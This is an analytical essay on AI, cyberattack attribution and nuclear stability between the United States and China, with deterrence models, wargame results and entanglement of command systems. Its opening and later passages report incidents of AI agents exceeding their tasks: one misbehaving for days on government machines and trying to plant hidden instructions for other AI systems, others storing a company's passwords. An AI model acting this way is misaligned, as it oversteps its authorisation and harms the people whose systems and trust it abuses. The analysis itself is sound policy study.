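AISI is part of the British government. A perfect investigation by the victims would have correctly identified British government machines, an American model operating them, and the United Kingdom as the responsible state, even though no British official had ordered an attack. The incident was fairly harmless because it involved a friendly government and some programmers. A similar incident would be more dangerous if a Chinese military AI agent, ordered only to map an American power company's network, shut something down because that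 looked like a way to complete its task.

Someone could also make a government's AI agent act against that government's wishes. Models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, and in the British incident the agent tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems to find. If a third party did this to a Chinese agent inside an American utility, genuine forensic evidence would lead to China.

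Stolen code can also mislead investigators about who attacked. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, North Korean hackers used a method of breaking into Windows that the NSA had developed and then lost. Taken alone, that part of the code would have pointed to the United States.

The Hugging Face case also reduces the value of denials. Beijing would presumably deny an attack if it had ordered it, if it had not, or if its own agents had carried it out without its knowledge, so Washington would learn nothing from a denial. It would learn much more if Beijing handed over computer records, but few governments would want to show an adversary how their hacking units work.

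### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a judgment of "probably China" can weaken. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, investigators assign a probability of 0.7 that China carried out an attack, 0.2 that another group did, and 0.1 that a rogue AI did. These starting estimates are called priors. A rogue AI is a system acting outside human control and against its developers' or users' intentions, and in this example it has no government behind it.

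The investigators then find that the attack came through a server that Chinese hackers have used before. They judge that they would find this in half of all Chinese attacks and in 30 per cent of attacks by either of the others. Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood:

- China: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- Another group: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- Rogue AI: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

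The total is 0.44, and China's share of it is 0.35 / 0.44, or about 0.80. Suppose China's leaders order only 60 per cent of such operations, and units or agents exceeding their instructions carry out the rest. The chance that China's leaders ordered the attack is then 0.80 × 0.6, or about 0.48. An adviser could truthfully tell the president that China was probably responsible but that its leaders probably had not ordered the attack.

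A false flag is an attack disguised as somebody else's work. Suppose that, instead of the server, investigators find a stronger clue, such as code they have seen only Chinese state hackers use. They expect to find this code in 90 per cent of Chinese attacks. The table shows how the result changes with their view of who else could have planted the code.

| Who could leave the clue | Likelihood: China | Likelihood: another group | Likelihood: rogue AI | China did it | China's leaders ordered it |
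|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only China | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Another group can copy it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| A rogue AI can copy it too | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

A forger wants investigators to stay in the top row, where they are 95 per cent sure of the wrong culprit. Investigators who allow for forgery are harder to fool, but they also learn less from a genuine clue. In the bottom row the clue is worthless, and China's share returns to the original 0.7. AI probably moves investigators toward the bottom row, because copying another group's code and habits is the kind of work that models do well.

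Better forensic work cannot raise the last column above 0.6 in this example, because even if investigators were certain that Chinese operators had carried out the attack, they would be only 60 per cent sure that the leaders had ordered it. If the server evidence stayed as it was and that 60 per cent rose to 90, the final figure would rise from 0.48 to 0.72, a much bigger gain than any row of the table shows. That would require a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order.

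These figures affect p, the estimated chance that the enemy will strike first. Suppose that late in a war over Taiwan, Washington would put p at 0.7 if it knew that Beijing had ordered the blackout, and at 0.1 if it knew Beijing had not. With a 0.48 chance of an order, p is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.52 × 0.1, or about 0.39, well below the first-strike threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example. Officials who treat "probably China" as "Beijing ordered it" would use 0.7, which is above the threshold.

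### Hiding behind the usual suspect

So far the priors have been fixed, but attackers can respond to them. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use game theory to study a defender with several possible attackers. When an attacker gets an opportunity, it compares its gain from attacking with a loss of 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender sees imperfect evidence. It may miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliating against the guilty party gives it a benefit y, which is less than 1. Retaliating against an innocent one gives it y − 1, a net loss. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only when

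β > 1 − y

where β is its confidence that the suspect did it. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

In this model, when one attacker becomes more suspect, the others become less so. In a simplified case, China and one other group have equally many opportunities to attack, and a certain pattern of evidence follows 90 per cent of the other group's attacks and 20 per cent of China's. If China attacks at half of its opportunities and the other group at a third, a defender who sees this pattern will be 75 per cent sure that the other group is guilty, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 and 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. If China then attacks at every opportunity, the other group can double its rate to two thirds and look no guiltier than before. Those extra attacks in turn make China slightly less suspect.

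Baliga and colleagues warn against Washington's tendency to plan deterrence one adversary at a time and to concentrate on China and Russia. If everyone expects Washington to blame those two, others can attack more freely, and their attacks give China and Russia cover. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three researchers add that retaliating hard against every attack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much bigger conflict.

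The model also predicts that an attacker will imitate an adversary that attacks often and is easy to recognise, because the defender is readiest to believe in that adversary's guilt. Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to American officials. China has a reputation similar to North Korea's. In 2009, researchers who uncovered GhostNet, a spying network that ran from China, said that another state might have been operating from Chinese territory to mislead them. This reputation can also help China, since it makes Chinese denials more believable.

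A rogue AI would make deterrence harder in this model. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course, and an uncontrolled AI may do none of these. In the model, it would attack whenever it could, and the defender could not deter it. Every other attacker could also try to escape blame by making the defender suspect the AI. They could do this to some extent even if no such AI existed, provided that governments gave it a sizeable prior probability.

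Better detection often strengthens deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms always does. So does catching a larger share of everyone's attacks, if the defender can still tell the attackers apart as well as before. But Baliga and colleagues also construct cases in which better detection weakens deterrence.

In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran needs to be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the other two thirds look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to escape notice, look Israeli or look Saudi. Iran retaliates whether an attack looks Israeli or Saudi, which limits Israel to attacking at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

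Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of these additional attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in evidence that points to Israel from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran stops acting on that evidence too, and Israel also begins to attack whenever it can.

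In another example, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. The code appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks and proves who was responsible when it does. But when it is missing, investigators become more inclined to suspect a false alarm. North Korea can exploit this hesitation, and its attack rate in the example rises from 25 to 33 per cent. AI that searches networks for intrusions could have either of these effects if it found many more intrusions without making their origin clear.

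*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating firmly when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. This is sensible advice between the United States and China too, but the defender there needs to be more certain. The basic model ends when the defender retaliates, whereas a wrongly accused nuclear power would respond. If a mistake is ten times as harmful and y is still 0.25, the defender needs to be 97.5 per cent sure, which is more than the 95 per cent in the top row of the table. An attacker who understands this could expect to avoid retaliation for a good deal of what it does, as long as it left some doubt about who was responsible.

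### Mistaken identity in a crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might handle such doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the most senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president after a worldwide cyberattack. Rogue AI agents were responsible, but the players had to work out what they were facing.

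The players preferred different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of these responses ruled out others. Threatening Beijing makes sense if Beijing ordered the attack, but threats would make it harder for Washington to get Chinese help in shutting down an AI that was attacking both countries. The players therefore wanted fast attribution above all, along with tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. Many of them thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it would already have spread so far.

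Four runs of a game can't predict what a real president would do, and the game covered only the American side. After a blackout in Shanghai, China's leaders would have to sort through the same suspects, and they would probably consider the United States a likely culprit before seeing any evidence.

A third party might want the United States or China to blame the other for an attack it did not make. A war that a third party starts between two powers in this way is called a catalytic war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed it among the ways a nuclear war could begin. The usual scenario was a single missile from an unknown submarine. American writers of the 1960s sometimes imagined China as the third party, starting a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

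No third party is known to have carried out a nuclear attack and hidden its role. Generous and colleagues note that satellites can detect a missile launch and laboratories can study the remains of a nuclear explosion, so a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay anonymous. They fear that AI could change this by helping to create weapons that are hard to trace, or by flooding an investigation with false evidence. A third party can already try to attack anonymously, and more cheaply, with a cyberattack.

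The closest real case was an accident. In February 1998, the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq when the Pentagon found intruders in its computers. The connections came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators suspected Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in California and Israel who were not trying to start a war.

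Deliberately provoking a war between the United States and China with a forged attack would be difficult. The forgery would have to convince an intelligence service that is looking for forgeries, the victim would have to retaliate before discovering the mistake, and the other power would then have to escalate. The plotter would also need a reason to want a war that would ruin most countries on earth, and would have to accept the risk that both powers would discover what it had done. A government is unlikely to take that risk. A small group that welcomed the destruction might, but until recently few such groups could have mounted the attack. Unintended provocations look more likely, such as a criminal gang or a runaway AI agent attacking a power company during a crisis.

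### Hours or weeks

Governments usually work out who attacked them. A serious attack has a motive and a political context, and the list of suspects is often short. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainians relied on. Western governments did not formally blame Russia until May, but few people doubted its responsibility before then. If the power failed at the American bases on Guam as a Chinese invasion fleet left port, it would be about as easy to infer that China was responsible.

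Rid and Buchanan's account supports this optimism in two ways. Investigators put more effort into more damaging attacks, so an attack on a national power grid would get the best analysts and every available source. Intelligence agencies may also be listening to the suspects already, and an agency that has penetrated a Chinese hacking unit might read the order before the attack. Governments often keep such knowledge secret, so the date of a public accusation can make attribution look slower than it is.

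AI also speeds up part of this work. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The company then knew what the intruder had done, but still did not know who the intruder was.

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and the two companies compared their evidence. It took only nine days because the company responsible was cooperating. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alarm, but by then its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days on the institute's own equipment. In Moonlight Maze, the Pentagon joined the investigation only the year after officials had discovered the theft.

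Political context can suggest a culprit within hours, but the suggestion may be wrong. The confrontation with Iraq made three teenagers look like the Iraqi government. A crisis over Taiwan would make it more likely that China was behind a blackout, but it would also be the best time for anyone else to imitate China. Context is even less useful for determining whether an attack was ordered. An intercepted command would settle that question, but an agent that exceeds its instructions leaves no command to intercept, and analysts who find none cannot easily tell whether it never existed or they missed it.

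Most attacks on infrastructure don't require a response within hours. A government can restore the power, put its forces on guard and investigate for a month, and still have its missiles. It can't wait that long if the intruder may be inside the networks that warn of a nuclear attack or carry the order to respond, because it might no longer be able to retaliate by the time investigators finished.

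## Cyber intrusions into nuclear command systems

A government that suspects an intruder in its nuclear command system may be unsure where that system ends. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021), a joint study by Chinese and American specialists, counts power supplies and other support systems as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because the rest cannot run without them. By that definition, a hacker who breaks into an electricity company that supplies a missile base could be inside the nuclear command system without knowing it.

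### Entanglement

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or their support systems, so that an attack meant for one looks like an attack on the other. The DF-26 missile is an example. A study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, also applies the term to conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or their command systems.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, draws attention to satellites, radars and communications that may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. His main example is the American satellites that detect missile launches. They would give Washington its first warning of a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles and help American forces shoot them down. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a sound conventional reason to disable them,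 since more of its missiles would then reach American air bases. Washington would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and might conclude that China had disabled the satellites to prepare for a nuclear attack.

*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning" and describes a related danger, the "damage-limitation window". A government that hopes to destroy enemy missiles before launch needs sensors and communications to find them. If a conventional war is wearing those systems down, the government may feel pressure to act before it loses the chance to limit the damage.

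Little public information exists on how far each country's conventional and nuclear systems overlap. Levite and colleagues described the overlap as of 2021. Both countries relied increasingly on satellites that served conventional and nuclear forces. The Pentagon was designing a network to link the sensors and communications of all its services, which officials had said would be "intertwined" with NC3. China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles and may command them through a single system. China's over-the-horizon radars may also serve both missions. Most outside accounts of China's systems rely on this kind of inference.

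The layout of a command network matters as much as the overlap between its nuclear and conventional missions. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, notes that the United States once depended on a few warning satellites that rarely supported conventional missions. It now collects data from many more sensors, so losing one matters less, but it sends the data to a small number of processing centres that serve both missions. Schneider expects the risk of inadvertent nuclear use to be highest with large shared centres like these. Moving nuclear work into separate centres would remove the ambiguity about which mission an attack was aimed at, but an enemy that wanted to disable the nuclear force would then know which centres to attack. A network of many small, purely nuclear parts would be the safest, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

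The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that countries have attacked dual-use systems without starting a nuclear war. It adds that entanglement can deter, because leaders may decide that such targets are too risky to attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit one of its early-warning radars in May 2024 and some of its nuclear-capable bombers a year later. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not have mistaken the attacks for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike, whereas Beijing could easily mistake a US attack on its dual-use systems for the start of an American one.

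### From an intrusion to a nuclear alert

The argument that an intrusion could bring two governments close to a nuclear war that neither wants has five steps.

1. Hackers working for one government enter a system that serves the other's conventional and nuclear forces.
2. The victim discovers them during a crisis.
3. It cannot rule out that they are preparing a disarming strike, an attack meant to knock out its nuclear forces before they can retaliate.
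4. It disperses its nuclear forces or raises their alert level.
5. The hackers' government takes this as preparation for a nuclear attack.

Both governments have reasons to break into each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Access could give early warning of an attack or reassurance that none is coming. Military planners also think about disabling such systems. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) cites a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that discusses paralysing an adversary's information networks and says planners must first analyse the adversary's command and warning systems. The United States has used cyber operations against North Korea's missiles, and Levite and colleagues report that this influenced Chinese views of what American hackers might do to China.

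Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that adversaries have incentives to break into nuclear command systems but stresses the operational difficulties. Schneider describes some of them. Command posts have few outside connections. Tapping a cable requires physical access, and interfering with a radio link requires being in range and breaking the encryption. Corrupting a weapon's components before installation could take years. These obstacles protect the core of the system but offer much less protection to contractors and power supplies.

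AI probably helps most with those easier targets. In AISI's hardest test, OpenAI's models beat a network that represented an ordinary company's, and a nuclear command post is presumably much better protected. But the tests show that preparing an attack on a company network can now take an afternoon. Buchanan and Cunningham's 2020 judgment that hackers who began preparing after a crisis had started would almost certainly be too late therefore no longer holds for such networks. An AI agent told to map military logistics around the Taiwan Strait might enter dozens of networks in a day, and its supervisors might not know which of them served nuclear forces. Human hackers have this problem too because, as Levite and colleagues note, both governments keep the people who know about NC3 apart from the people who run cyber operations.

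Governments are more likely to discover intrusions in a crisis, because that is when they expect attacks and search hardest. Intrusions have alarmed American officials even in calmer times. After Russian hackers broke into Pentagon systems in 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that no outsider's presence there could be a good thing, whatever the reason for it. A government with strong defences can avoid discovering intruders during a crisis by finding them in peacetime. Buchanan and Cunningham thought the United States was better placed to do this than China, which probably lagged in tracing attacks to their source.

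AI defences would help protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but during a crisis they could also raise false alarms. NC3 is a mix of old and new equipment that few people fully understand, and a program that flags unusual behaviour will sometimes flag a fault rather than an attack. One of the four scenarios that most worry Levite and colleagues begins with a malfunction or human error that a nervous government blames on a cyberattack. They expect such cases to become more likely as AI enters nuclear command systems.

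### Guessing what the intruder wants

Littleton's utility faced the problem of telling a spy from a saboteur. That problem is worse in a nuclear system because a wrong guess could leave a country unable to retaliate. Both militaries understand that spying and sabotage look alike. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, another Academy of Military Science book, says that an operator can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key.

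The intruder can do little to reassure the victim. As Buchanan and Cunningham explain, a government that admits which networks it has entered will lose its access. It can promise only to spy, but the victim could not see it change its mind later. Acton adds that a government might also wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack if malware spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or if it blamed its opponent for a third party's intrusion. China seems especially concerned about cyber operations against dual-use command systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018).

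A government's reaction to an intrusion would depend heavily on who was advising its leaders. Network defenders see intrusions all the time, but they may not be the ones advising the president or the Central Military Commission. Buchanan and Cunningham worry that senior generalists would find a routine break-in much more alarming. They also cite psychological research suggesting that anger makes people more willing to take risks, while fear makes them more cautious. A leader who felt betrayed by the discovery might therefore react differently from one who was only frightened by it.

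Some Chinese specialists doubt that leaders would assume they were under attack just because they could not rule it out. Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology uses the same records of past cyberattacks as Western researchers and finds that governments do not inevitably assume the worst. *The Science of Military Strategy* also judged that cyber reconnaissance was unlikely to start a crisis or a war, but it did not reconcile this with its remark about pressing a key.

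The record supports Liu's view of ordinary cyberattacks, but there is no publicly known case of a government finding its opponent inside its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems during a nuclear crisis. China's past restraint may also have had another cause. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that for most of this period China would have expected to lose a conventional war with the United States, which is a good reason to ignore a provocation. That reason gets weaker as Chinese forces improve.

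AI can also make it harder for the victim to judge whether its own data are reliable. Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that make officers distrust their data. A warning centre that uses AI to combine many sensors can discard a false reading from one sensor. But if an intruder alters data inside the centre, officers who do not understand how the software reaches its conclusions may stop trusting any of them. Schneider is somewhat reassured that people have been very cautious about nuclear alarms in the past. Asking another AI system for advice might not settle the matter. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question about nuclear escalation five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

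### Readying the forces

A government that fears for its nuclear command system might move missile launchers out of their bases, prepare to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Buchanan and Cunningham also consider harsher responses, such as a conventional or cyber strike on the hackers' forces. A milder response would be to expel the intruder, switch to backup systems or telephone the other side, though a thorough clean-up takes time and the intruder may return.

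Dispersing missiles protects them, but a Chinese dispersal could look to American analysts like preparation for a first strike. The analysts who watch Chinese missile bases may not know about recent American cyber intrusions, so an alert that Beijing considered a response to one could look unprovoked in Washington. Levite and colleagues observe that detailed intelligence may be the only way to tell a defensive alert from an offensive one, which is an argument for keeping covert access to Chinese command systems. But China would try to cut off that access as soon as it found the intrusion, and Washington would then lose its best view of Chinese intentions just as Chinese launchers began to move. AI that searches satellite images could detect the movement sooner, but it would not show the reason for it.

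The argument needs all five steps, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. Suppose each step has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If AI raised every step to 70 per cent, the chance would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how modest changes at several steps can compound into a large one. Even then, a higher estimate of the chance of attack may not be enough to make anyone strike.

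Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials knew of the danger and that the Obama administration had required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have serious consequences. The first Trump administration gave commanders more freedom. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign in Chinese military writings of procedures for managing the danger. Chinese officers may have considered it and been unworried, but more probably they had not considered it. The evidence is now six years old, and China has since replaced the force that ran its military hacking.

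### An exploit that works only in secret

An intruder that has found a way to disable the other side's nuclear forces poses a different danger from a spy whom the victim misunderstands. The intruder might hope to use this exploit as a threat, but *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that such operations undermine deterrence and make war more likely. Unlike a nuclear missile, which deters because the enemy knows about it, an exploit against NC3 works only while it is secret, because the enemy would fix the flaw if it knew.

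A small example shows how this could cause a war. Washington and Beijing are in a dispute over something worth 50 to Washington. War would cost Washington 100 if China could retaliate with nuclear weapons and 20 if it could not. Beijing believes that its forces work, so it expects Washington to give up 50 rather than suffer 100, and it stands firm. But Washington has a secret exploit that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of disabling China's forces. It puts the cost of war at

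0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36

This is less than 50, so Washington prefers to fight. The two governments end up at war even though each has reasoned sensibly from what it knows. Beijing might well have backed down had it known about the exploit, but Washington could not reveal it, because Beijing would then have repaired the flaw and the cost of war would have gone back up to 100.

Gartzke and Lindsay call this a commitment problem. The holder of the exploit could lose its advantage at any time, so it has a reason to back the exploit with visible military threats while the advantage lasts.

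A government can reduce the problem by revealing part of its cyber capability. Levite and colleagues suggest that if it let an adversary discover one intrusion, the adversary would worry about others even after fixing the flaw, and might become more careful. AI could make this easier, because a government that can find new flaws quickly can replace the one it reveals. However, the adversary might instead respond by allowing local commanders to launch on their own authority. AI defences also shorten the time an exploit remains usable, which adds to the pressure to use it early.

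The example depends heavily on Washington's confidence in the exploit. Fighting is a better choice than giving way only if the exploit has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of working. Nobody can be sure of that without trying it on the real system, so a cautious government would hesitate.

### A wargame with 580 players

History can't show how people behave when they hold such an exploit or fear that an enemy does. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this with 580 players, most of them American and more than half of them senior professionals. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power facing an equally strong rival.

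In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, more intense scenario, the rival invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had an exploit that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had the same exploit against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

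| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | had none | had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The teams with only a vulnerability did not rush to use their weapons before losing them. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained, some because they doubted their weapons would work. In the second scenario, these teams were the least likely to go on nuclear alert, while almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit did so.

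The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four did not use it. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit put one in their plans anyway. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. In the example above, this overconfidence would lead a government to fight when it ought to give way.

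To protect itself, one vulnerable team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell the rival. Others proposed automatic retaliation. Such measures reduce the temptation to strike first but increase the chance that a malfunction or an officer's mistake will start a war.

These results weaken the claim that a government will raise its alert level if its command system is compromised. They provide less evidence about how the government would interpret the intrusion or how its rival would interpret the alert. The vulnerable teams were briefed on what the rival's exploit would do, so they never had to decide whether an intruder was a spy. No opposing team responded to their plans, so nobody could misread an alert. The nuclear results also rest on few cases. If the researchers divided the teams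 about evenly, 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent roughly three.

The two sides in the game were equals, unlike the United States and China. The exploit was far more powerful than Schneider and colleagues think likely in practice. They chose it so that if it made no difference, they could conclude that weaker exploits would not either. AI makes such an exploit somewhat more plausible, and a model's repeated successes on test networks could give leaders the kind of confidence that the players showed.

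### What China expects

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing would behave like the restrained teams in the game. Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional war could push China towards using nuclear weapons first, despite its no-first-use policy. An American campaign against Chinese submarines, missile bases, air defences and command networks would destroy or endanger parts of the nuclear force, even if Washington wanted only to win the conventional war. Chinese leaders, inclined in wartime to believe the worst of the United States, might then decide that limited nuclear use was their least bad option.

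Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel examined Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese specialists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which gave leaders a strong reason not to start even a small one. Under its doctrine, China would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and it had no short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield. The strategists were also confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional. This worried Cunningham and Fravel because people who don't expect escalation are less likely to notice that they are causing it.

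The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Talmadge asks what Chinese leaders might do under pressure they have never experienced, which peacetime writings cannot show. Cunningham and Fravel describe plans and weapons, which are hard to change during a war. A government that has never prepared for limited nuclear use would have to improvise it. Cunningham and Fravel's findings make deliberate Chinese first use look less likely, but they also suggest that China would take risks with American nuclear systems without recognizing them as risks.

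Levite and colleagues report that Chinese hackers assume Americans know China's arsenal is too small for a disarming strike, and so may underestimate how threatening their spying would look. American officials who doubt China's no-first-use pledge and have watched its arsenal double may not believe it is too small for such a strike.

The growth of the arsenal also affects Talmadge's argument. A conventional campaign would probably destroy a smaller share of 620 warheads than of 290, which gives Chinese leaders less cause for panic. But the Pentagon believes that China is also preparing its forces to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Such forces need working radars and satellites, so an American intrusion into a Chinese radar, even one aimed only at conventional air defences, would be more alarming now than when Talmadge wrote.

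## Can AI put nuclear retaliation in doubt?

China would have little reason to launch on warning if it were sure that enough of its weapons would survive a disarming first strike. Strategists have long considered such a strike almost impossible against a country that hides its weapons well, but AI could make hiding harder.

The attacker would have to destroy the missiles in silos, whose positions it already knows, and find the ones on trucks and submarines. It would have to track the moving ones until its weapons arrived, and destroy nearly all the missiles before the victim could launch them. Its missile defences would then have to stop any that the victim did launch. An attack on the victim's command networks might give the attacker more time.

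### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

Suppose a country has 100 warheads on mobile launchers and submarines, the part of its force that it expects to survive. The attacker finds and destroys a share s of them, and its missile defence stops a share d of the rest. The number that arrive is, on average,

100 × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

If s is 95 per cent, five warheads survive. A defence that stops half of those lets 2.5 through.

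| Survivable warheads | Found and destroyed | Intercepted | Arrive, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | none | 5 |
| 100 | 95% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 1 |
| 200 | 95% | 50% | 5 |

Small failures in finding weapons require large improvements in the defence. If s falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the defence has to improve from 50 to 75 per cent to compensate. Even 95 per cent is hard to reach, because the attacker has to succeed at several tasks in a row. An attacker that finds 97 per cent of the weapons, keeps track of 97 per cent of those and destroys 97 per cent of what it tracks has an s of only 91 per cent.

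A president would also want to know the chance that no warhead gets through. If each warhead's fate is independent, that chance is about 8 per cent in the second row and 61 per cent in the fourth. An attacker whose defence stops half of the warheads launched would need to destroy about 99.8 per cent of them before launch to be 90 per cent sure that none gets through. In reality the warheads' fates are linked, because missiles on the same submarine tend to survive or be destroyed together. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so an attacker that found every truck but missed one submarine could face at least a dozen warheads.

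How few surviving warheads an attacker would accept is a political question. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two answers in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that even a tenth of China's arsenal would do so much damage that destroying the rest hardly matters. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. In the model of the first-strike threshold, these supporters think L1, the loss from striking first, falls steadily as the attacker becomes able to destroy more warheads, while the academics think it barely falls until almost no warheads survive.

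### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. They thought the United States should improve its ability to destroy other countries' arsenals and avoid cutting its own. Their strongest evidence concerned silos. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article, put the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017.

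At that rate, two warheads aimed at each of China's roughly 320 new silos would leave about three intact, if the failures were independent. This would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. Many of the silos may be empty, but the attacker would have to hit those too unless it knew which they were.

Lieber and Press were more cautious about mobile missiles, which they said remained hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's. The United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can process their data much faster. AI is well suited to this work. Winter-Levy doubts that a disarming strike is feasible, but told 80,000 Hours that spotting launchers was in many ways a proven application of AI. American agencies probably collect more images and signals than their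 analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them.

Finding a mobile launcher is only useful if it is still nearby when the weapon lands. After ten minutes at 60 km/h, a truck on open ground could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is under 13 square kilometres. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) used a RAND model to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need. To be confident of destroying one launcher from a submarine ten minutes away, the attacker needed three large warheads or five smaller ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do it, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work.

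Geist and Lohn, looking ahead to 2040, considered automatic target recognition forbiddingly difficult. It has proved easier than they expected, but the flight-time problem remains. Better image analysis can help direct a missile to its target, but it doesn't shorten the flight.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the boldest recent forecast about submarines. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and laser satellites would search the upper 200 metres of the ocean in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Pimpale argues mainly that such systems have been too expensive, rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of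 military hardware by a factor of ten by automating most of the engineering and paperwork.

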